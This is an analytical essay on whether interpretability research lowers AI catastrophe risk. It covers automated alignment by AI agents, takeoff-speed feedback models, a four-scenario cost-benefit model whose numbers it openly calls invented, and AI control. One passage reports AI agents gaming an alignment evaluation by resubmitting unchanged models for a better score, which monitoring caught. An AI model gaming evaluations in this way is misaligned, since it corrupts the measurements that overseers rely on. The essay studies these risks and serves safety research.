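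In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct the same ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. This setup is closer to what a takeoff would require, since each generation of AI would have to help make a stronger one safe. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated behavioural audit that covered only those faults. The released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

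Most of this work was training rather than interpretability. But when the agents worked on jailbreaks, they combined safety training with edits to the direction in a model's activations that represents refusal, a technique from interpretability research. AI could probably improve probes in a similar way, because researchers can score a probe against known answers. Scoring a search for a dangerous goal that nobody has thought of is much harder.

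Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability for this kind of reason. Some failures may appear only when a model works for days, so each attempt to fix them would take much longer than half an hour. Their agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Monitoring caught these cases, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

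Even honest AIs doing alignment research could create false assurance. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of tasks where people can't easily judge whether an answer is right. The results could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither humans nor AI notice, so people would wrongly believe that the next model was safe. Interpretability seems especially vulnerable, since some methods produce plausible explanations even of networks that have learned nothing, and an AI could write thousands of such explanations in a day. One safeguard would be to use each explanation to predict how the model will behave on new inputs, and to count only correct predictions as support.

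### The self-redesign objection

Some people objected in 2023 that an AI able to interpret its own network could also redesign it. A commenter on Soares's essay thought that letting an AI analyse its own workings might lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly helps build better AI. Others called the danger a "foom overhang", a store of understanding that AI could suddenly turn into very rapid progress.

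On this view, an AI that explains its own algorithms would find parts that waste computation. It could then design a version without the waste, and that version might be better at finding further improvements. This would raise f in the compounding formula. An increase from 0.2 to 0.3 raises the total gain from 1.25 units to 1.43, while an increase from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles it from 5 to 10. The same discovery is therefore much more dangerous when AI is already speeding up its own development.

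But AI doesn't have to understand itself to help build better AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive improvement can involve many AI agents, humans and automated tests, without any single AI rewriting itself. Chen and colleagues' agents improved models largely by trying methods and keeping those that scored well. A fast takeoff could happen the same way, and people who had given up interpretability research to prevent it would have one less way to check the resulting systems.

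Another commenter on Soares's essay expected capability advances based on interpretability to be interpretable themselves. H3 and Mamba don't support this, since researchers had to adapt their interpretability tools to recurrent networks. The objection is strongest when people ask AI for a general theory of how its network computes, and much weaker when they ask for a detector of one kind of deception.

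Research on keeping a self-improving AI safe raises the same problem. One commenter imagined using a small, closed environment to test whether an AI keeps its values as it improves itself. Any successful self-improvement technique found this way would be immediately useful to reckless developers.

### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in the number of researchers or chips. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, it happens if

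return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Based on past data, the first term is set to 1 and the third to about 6.5, so the second has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, therefore has to raise research productivity by about 15%.

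The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive, after a period in which Claude models gained about 16 points. That works out to a compounding productivity gain of about 9% per point (the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, so the true gain per point is probably below 9%.

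The product of the three terms is f in the compounding formula. Dividing 9% by 15% gives 0.6, so one unit of gain would grow to about 2.5. If AI had only doubled productivity, f would be about 0.3 and the total about 1.4. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but did not yet believe it was twice as fast.

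Both values of f are below 1, but both are averages, so a recent increase may not show. If one of the two doublings in the fourfold gain had come with the last four points, each of those points would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. In a note from METR (2026), two of the researchers behind the model call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Confidential data may not settle the question either. METR saw such data for its November assessment of Anthropic, but much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about how to read it.

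Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers another measure, an index of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a human supervises. It wasn't fully autonomous in any area. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that companies have no standard way to measure this and that using AI to rate AI's work carries risks.

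This index can rise rapidly while research speed rises much less. If AI made 26% of the work instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The slowest remaining step then matters most, and at Anthropic that step is now human code review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A company in a race might be tempted to cut back on review, and it could use a clean scan of the AI's internals to justify doing so.

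Progress could also accelerate greatly before AI becomes fully autonomous. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises an earlier Anthropic risk assessment for missing this possibility.

### The dispute over takeoff speed

People who expect a fast takeoff often cite the number of AI researchers that companies will soon be able to run. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that each leading laboratory's effective workforce will grow from thousands to tens and then hundreds of thousands, and that these workers' only objective will be "to make themselves smarter".

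Sceptics doubt that the extra workers will keep finding improvements. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that picks only the low-hanging apples, to describe how AI can contribute to research by finding only the easy improvements. METR tested six AI models on speeding up the training of a small language model, which human contributors had already made 33 times as fast in 82 steps. The Decoder reports that each AI model could spend up to $10,000 and that the models made only small contributions. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that people needed about $2,500 worth of work for each further 1% gain in speed.

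Limited computing power for experiments, a lack of useful data and political opposition could also slow AI research, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Local protests led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But according to the METR note, the evidence for any technical bottleneck isn't overwhelming. According to The Decoder, Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because it sees no sign of progress flattening, and it expects efficiency to keep rising while humans set the direction.

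Cunningham and colleagues think narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term than broad ones. AI might become far better at programming, mathematics and improving algorithms, where a computer can check the answer, while it improves slowly at work that requires judgment. This kind of takeoff would be unfavourable for interpretability. Capability insights would compound quickly and AI would improve probes for known kinds of misbehaviour, but people would still be working at roughly their present speed to find out what else a model might be hiding.

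## A worked comparison of four scenarios

Combining short or long timelines with fast or slow takeoff gives four scenarios, and interpretability research may do good in some and harm in others. A small model can add up the effects in each. Its numbers are all invented, so it can illustrate which assumptions determine whether the net effect is positive or negative, but it isn't evidence for either.

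AI that can do most cognitive work arrives within about three years in the short scenarios and after about twenty in the long ones. The model compares a future in which all interpretability research continues with one in which it all stops now. The result is the number of percentage points by which the research lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe, so +1 could mean a fall from 10% to 9%.

### Adding up the effects

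Net = 2·m·r + 2·(q − (1 − s)) − a·c − M

The direct benefit of using interpretability tools to monitor models and fix their faults is 2·m·r. Here m is the tools' maturity, from 0 (useless) to 1 (as good as they could be), and r is the share of their usefulness that remains after changes of architecture. Perfect tools that kept all their usefulness would remove 2 points of risk.

The next part is the effect of audits on releases. Here q is the chance that a developer would release an unsafe model without an audit, and s is the share of unsafe models that an audit catches. (The earlier release condition used r for the release chance and m for the miss rate.) As before, if developers always follow the audit, an unsafe model's chance of release changes from q to 1 − s. Suppose releasing every unsafe model would add 10 points of risk, and audits decide 20% of releases. The number in front of the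 bracket is then 10 × 0.2 = 2.

Capability spillover brings powerful AI forward by *a* months, and each lost month adds *c* points of risk. *M* is the harm from attackers who use the research.

| | Short, fast | Short, slow | Long, fast | Long, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maturity of the tools (m) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Usefulness retained (r) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Chance of release without an audit (q) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
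| Share of unsafe models caught (s) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Months of acceleration (a) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3 | 3 |
| Risk added per month (c) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Direct benefit | +0.54 | +0.72 | +0.56 | +0.80 |
| Effect of audits | +0.60 | +0.40 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| Capability spillover | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.90 | −0.30 |
| Harm from attackers (M) | −0.10 | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| **Net** | **+0.94** | **+0.70** | **−0.24** | **+0.10** |

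On a short timeline with a fast takeoff, the direct benefit is 2 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.54. Without audits, developers would release 90% of unsafe models. Audits miss 60% of them, so audits contribute 2 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.60. Spillover reduces the total by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, and attackers reduce it by another 0.10. The net is 0.54 + 0.60 − 0.10 − 0.10 = +0.94.

### Why these numbers

Maturity is low on short timelines because the tools are still weak and people can't always tell which results to trust. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues) argues that many findings go unused in medical AI and autonomous systems because nobody can certify that they are valid. It cites two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for a comparison. With twenty years,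 the field could settle many such conflicts, so maturity rises to 0.7 or 0.8. It is slightly higher in a slow takeoff because researchers have time to improve the tools on successive generations of models.

The transformer will probably still be in use in three years, so interpretability tools retain 90% of their usefulness on a short timeline. Over twenty years they retain about half, as in the earlier illustration with three generations of architecture. The figure drops to 40% in a fast takeoff because AI may design new architectures faster than anyone adapts the tools. If AI mostly improves existing designs, 40% is too low.

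Developers have more to lose by waiting in a fast takeoff than when they have decades ahead of them, so the chance of release without an audit falls from 0.9 in the most hurried scenario to 0.3 in the least hurried.

The share of unsafe models that audits catch ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. These values are generous, since the best tool on AuditBench reached only 58%. The share is higher in a slow takeoff because auditors have more chances to learn from their mistakes. For example, Anthropic has described a plan to audit a model several times during training, using interpretability among other methods. If an audit found signs of misalignment, the developer would look for the cause, rewind training as far as necessary and try again.

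Repeating the audit helps only if the retraining works. If the model is still unsafe after retraining, a second independent audit gives it a 75% chance of passing at least one of the two, so s falls from 0.5 to 0.25. On a short timeline with a slow takeoff, that lowers the net from +0.70 to +0.20.

The spillover figures start from the rough estimate that interpretability's contribution to Hyena brought powerful AI forward by 12 days. The short scenarios allow six to nine days. Three months would take seven or eight contributions of that size, which is possible over twenty years but hardly certain, since other people might make the same discoveries anyway. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, warns against relying on that argument. It contends that pushing capabilities does much more harm than it may appear to, even if others are likely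 to do similar work soon.

Losing a month matters more when few months are left and when AI is improving quickly, so the risk per month is highest on a short timeline with a fast takeoff. The harm also depends on which month is lost. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that safety work progresses moderately before human-level AI exists, then very rapidly for some weeks or months because researchers can finally study the real system, and slows again once they have solved the easier problems. On this view, researchers lose a month of moderate progress if an insight only brings human-level AI forward by a month, but far more if it makes developers cut short a pause afterwards. Spillover from today's papers mostly causes the smaller loss. With a risk of 0.1 points per month instead of 0.3, the long scenario with a fast takeoff would come out at +0.36.

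Together, a and c imply that spillover adds 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points of risk. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post guessed that publication norms could change the speed of capabilities progress by about 10%, and that this could raise or lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1 to 1 percentage points. The similar range is weak support for this estimate, because both are guesses.

Attackers gain most from a slow takeoff, which gives them years with capable open models. The 0.2 for a long timeline is the hardest figure to justify. It depends on society using the extra decades to prepare for misuse, but the harm could grow if developers invent safeguards that withstand fine-tuning. If the harm from attackers were 0.3, as on the short timeline, the net would be zero.

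### Applying the three criteria

Someone who gives each scenario a probability of 25% gets an expected effect of

(0.94 + 0.70 − 0.24 + 0.10) / 4 = +0.375

The research therefore meets the most lenient criterion, a positive expected effect under one assignment of probabilities. It fails the most demanding one, because it does harm on a long timeline with a fast takeoff.

Under the intermediate criterion, the result depends on which probabilities someone considers reasonable. For a person who is certain that timelines are long and gives a fast takeoff probability x, the expected effect is

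−0.24x + 0.10(1 − x) = 0.10 − 0.34x

This is negative once x exceeds 29%. If the person considers any value of x from 20% to 50% reasonable, the research isn't robustly positive by their estimates, even though it is positive at 20%.

Interpretability research reduces risk by at least 0.70 points in the short-timeline scenarios and increases it by at most 0.24 points in the long-timeline ones. Anyone who gives short timelines a probability of at least 26% should therefore expect the research to reduce risk overall, whatever they believe about takeoff speed.

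That agreement depends on having only two timelines. The early 2030s may be worse than either, because designers could have time to use a general theory before auditors do. A scenario between the two timelines might have r at 0.7, q at 0.7, s at 0.5, two months of acceleration at 0.4 points each, and 0.2 points of harm from attackers. If the tools are half mature, the net is +0.10. But if partial understanding of a network is of little use, as Soares fears, a maturity of 0.2 is more appropriate, and the net is −0.32. The positive results on short timelines are therefore not much reassurance for someone who expects powerful AI around 2032.

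### What changes the sign

The loss on a long timeline with a fast takeoff is small enough that a change in any one of several inputs removes it.

| Input changed | From | To | New net | Sign changes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months of acceleration (a) | 3 | 1 | +0.36 | 2.2 |
| Chance of release without an audit (q) | 0.6 | 0.9 | +0.36 | 0.72 |
| Usefulness retained (r) | 0.4 | 0.8 | +0.32 | 0.57 |

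Researchers can partly control the first input by choosing safer topics or smaller audiences. They can also influence how much of their usefulness the tools keep by preferring methods that work on many architectures. The research looks better in the middle row only because there are more unsafe releases for audits to prevent. A world where developers release 90% of unsafe models is still more dangerous than one where they release 60%.

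If acceleration fell to one month on both long timelines, the research would be positive in all four scenarios, at +0.94, +0.70, +0.36 and +0.30. This is a reason to keep risky results private, but secrecy would probably also slow the tools' development. In a slow takeoff, secrecy would be worthwhile only if the tools' maturity stayed above 0.6, compared with 0.8 under open publication. In a fast takeoff, secrecy would score −0.20 even if the tools never became useful, slightly better than the −0.24 under open publication. These comparisons hold the quality of audits fixed, so they probably overstate the benefit of secrecy.

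The quality of audits matters more than any input in the small table, because it affects all four scenarios. Bostrom's paper has a simple model of safety testing in which a system's chance of failing a test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 20% risk then passes 80% of the time and one with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time, so passing one test hardly distinguishes them. If interpretability audits caught only 20% of unsafe models in every scenario, the average would fall from +0.375 to −0.225. On a long timeline with a slow takeoff, where developers would otherwise be careful, the net would be −0.70.

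Bostrom also stresses that a test has value only if the people who decide on deployment respond to it. Interpretability has not yet been the stated reason for releasing or withholding a model, so the assumption that audits decide 20% of releases may be too high. If they decided none, the average would be +0.125. The result for a long timeline with a slow takeoff would be better, at +0.30, because audits could no longer replace the developers' own caution. With a fast takeoff, the result would be worse, at −0.44.

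No level of audit influence makes the net effect positive in all four scenarios. On a long timeline with a slow takeoff, the net effect turns negative when audits decide more than 30% of releases. With a fast takeoff, it turns positive only when they decide more than 44%.

How developers use a clean result makes a bigger difference. Suppose they require a clean audit on top of their existing requirements, and the two fail independently. An unsafe model's chance of release is then q(1 − s) instead of 1 − s. On a long timeline with a slow takeoff, that is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. Audits then remove 0.36 points of risk instead of adding 0.20, and the net rises from +0.10 to +0.66. The other results become +1.06, +1.00 and, on a long timeline with a fast takeoff, +0.16.

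The research would then be positive in every scenario without having to change. In practice, shared blind spots would reduce the benefit, and it would disappear if developers relaxed their other requirements.

### The same pattern in AI control

DiGiovanni's estimates for AI control also combined invented inputs, and the results were some positive and some negative. Unlike his totals, the four-scenario model's results don't depend on how good a future under human control would be, so they are easier to test against evidence.

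He warns against averaging such estimates with equal weights, the method that produced the +0.375. Following his approach, we would give each input a range and look at every combination. For a short timeline with a fast takeoff, suppose that maturity ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, the chance of release from 0.7 to 0.95, the share of unsafe models caught from 0.2 to 0.6, acceleration from 0.1 to 0.5 months, and the harm from attackers from 0.05 to 0.2 points. The net then ranges from −0.47 to +1.90, so it could be negative or positive even in the most favourable scenario.

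But changing any one of these inputs to its worst value leaves the net above +0.5. The net turns negative only if at least three of them, such as maturity, the chance of release and the share caught, have bad values. One could reasonably leave out that combination as too unlikely, but DiGiovanni would presumably ask what evidence rules it out. For maturity and the share caught, that evidence has to come from tests on models in which researchers planted flaws.

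*The Learning Trap*, a reply to his argument, reports simulations of agents that face this kind of choice repeatedly. One agent did nothing whenever its estimates were too wide to favour another option. It never acted in 300 runs, so it never learned anything that would have narrowed its estimates. Another agent had equally wide estimates but picked freely among the options it couldn't rank, and it did as well as an agent with precise probabilities. *The Learning Trap* concedes that in a single decision without feedback, acting on a best guess works no better than flipping a coin.

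Interpretability research falls somewhere between these two cases. Auditing games can show within months what share of flaws researchers catch, while a paper's influence on new architectures may take years to become visible. Researchers can't estimate the risk of a catastrophe by observing several. They could therefore publish openly at first and become more secretive if spillover turned out to be large. The model leaves out this option because it fixes every input in advance. The option is most useful on long timelines, where the model's results are worst. It is less useful if takeoff is fast and people discover the spillover only after takeoff begins.

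### What the model leaves out

The formula treats its inputs as independent, but several probably move together. If good tools are also more useful to designers, maturity and acceleration should rise together. On a long timeline with a fast takeoff, raising both by a quarter lowers the net to −0.325, because spillover grows by more than the direct benefit. But better tools should also catch more unsafe models, and if s rises by a quarter as well, the net improves to −0.075. Whether progress in the field helps in this scenario therefore depends on whether audits also improve.

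Acceleration and the risk per month could be related too. Suppose acceleration is equally likely to be one month or five, and the risk per month equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5 points. The averages are still 3 and 0.3. If the two are independent, the average cost is still 0.9 points. But if the large acceleration always comes with the high risk, for instance because both result from a close race, the average cost is

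(1 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.5) / 2 = 1.3

The net for a long timeline with a fast takeoff then falls from −0.24 to −0.64. Multiplying averages hides this.

An average can also hide how rare the harm is. A comment in *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, which discusses H3, argues that few capability advances last, so one case is weak evidence about the next, but that a single advance inspired by interpretability could have a very large effect. Suppose there is an 80% chance of no acceleration and a 20% chance of 15 months, which still averages three months. On a long timeline with a fast takeoff, the research does 0.66 points of good in four cases out of five and 3.84 points of harm in the fifth. The expected effect is still −0.24, although someone looking back would most likely find that the research had done only good.

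The measure excludes some effects. For example, if powerful AI arrives sooner, people spend less time exposed to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, before it can help prevent them. GiveWell (2015), a charity evaluator, estimated this benefit using a survey in which the median participant put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, with 5 points of that from AI. In its estimate, bringing advanced AI forward by one year reduced the other risks by 0.16 points. Three months would therefore reduce them by about 0.04 points, while the model adds 0.9 points of AI risk for the same three months in a fast takeoff. The benefit would outweigh the harm only if each lost month added less than about 0.014 points of AI risk.

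Other effects are missing because nobody has thought of them. One could add a term u for these, but there is little evidence about its size or sign. The result for a long timeline with a slow takeoff is only +0.10, so an unforeseen harm of a tenth of a percentage point would cancel it. Cancelling the result for the most favourable scenario would take a harm nine times as large. Leaving u out assumes that it averages zero, an assumption DiGiovanni rejects.

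The model also leaves out what researchers would do otherwise. Suppose the same people could work on AI control and remove 0.5 points of risk in every scenario. Interpretability would still be positive on average, at +0.375 points, but switching to control would be better by 0.125 points. Interpretability would be better by at least 0.2 points on short timelines, and control would be better by at least 0.4 on long ones. This comparison covers the field as a whole, whereas someone choosing a job adds only a small part of the field's work, and the effect of that part depends on the topic.
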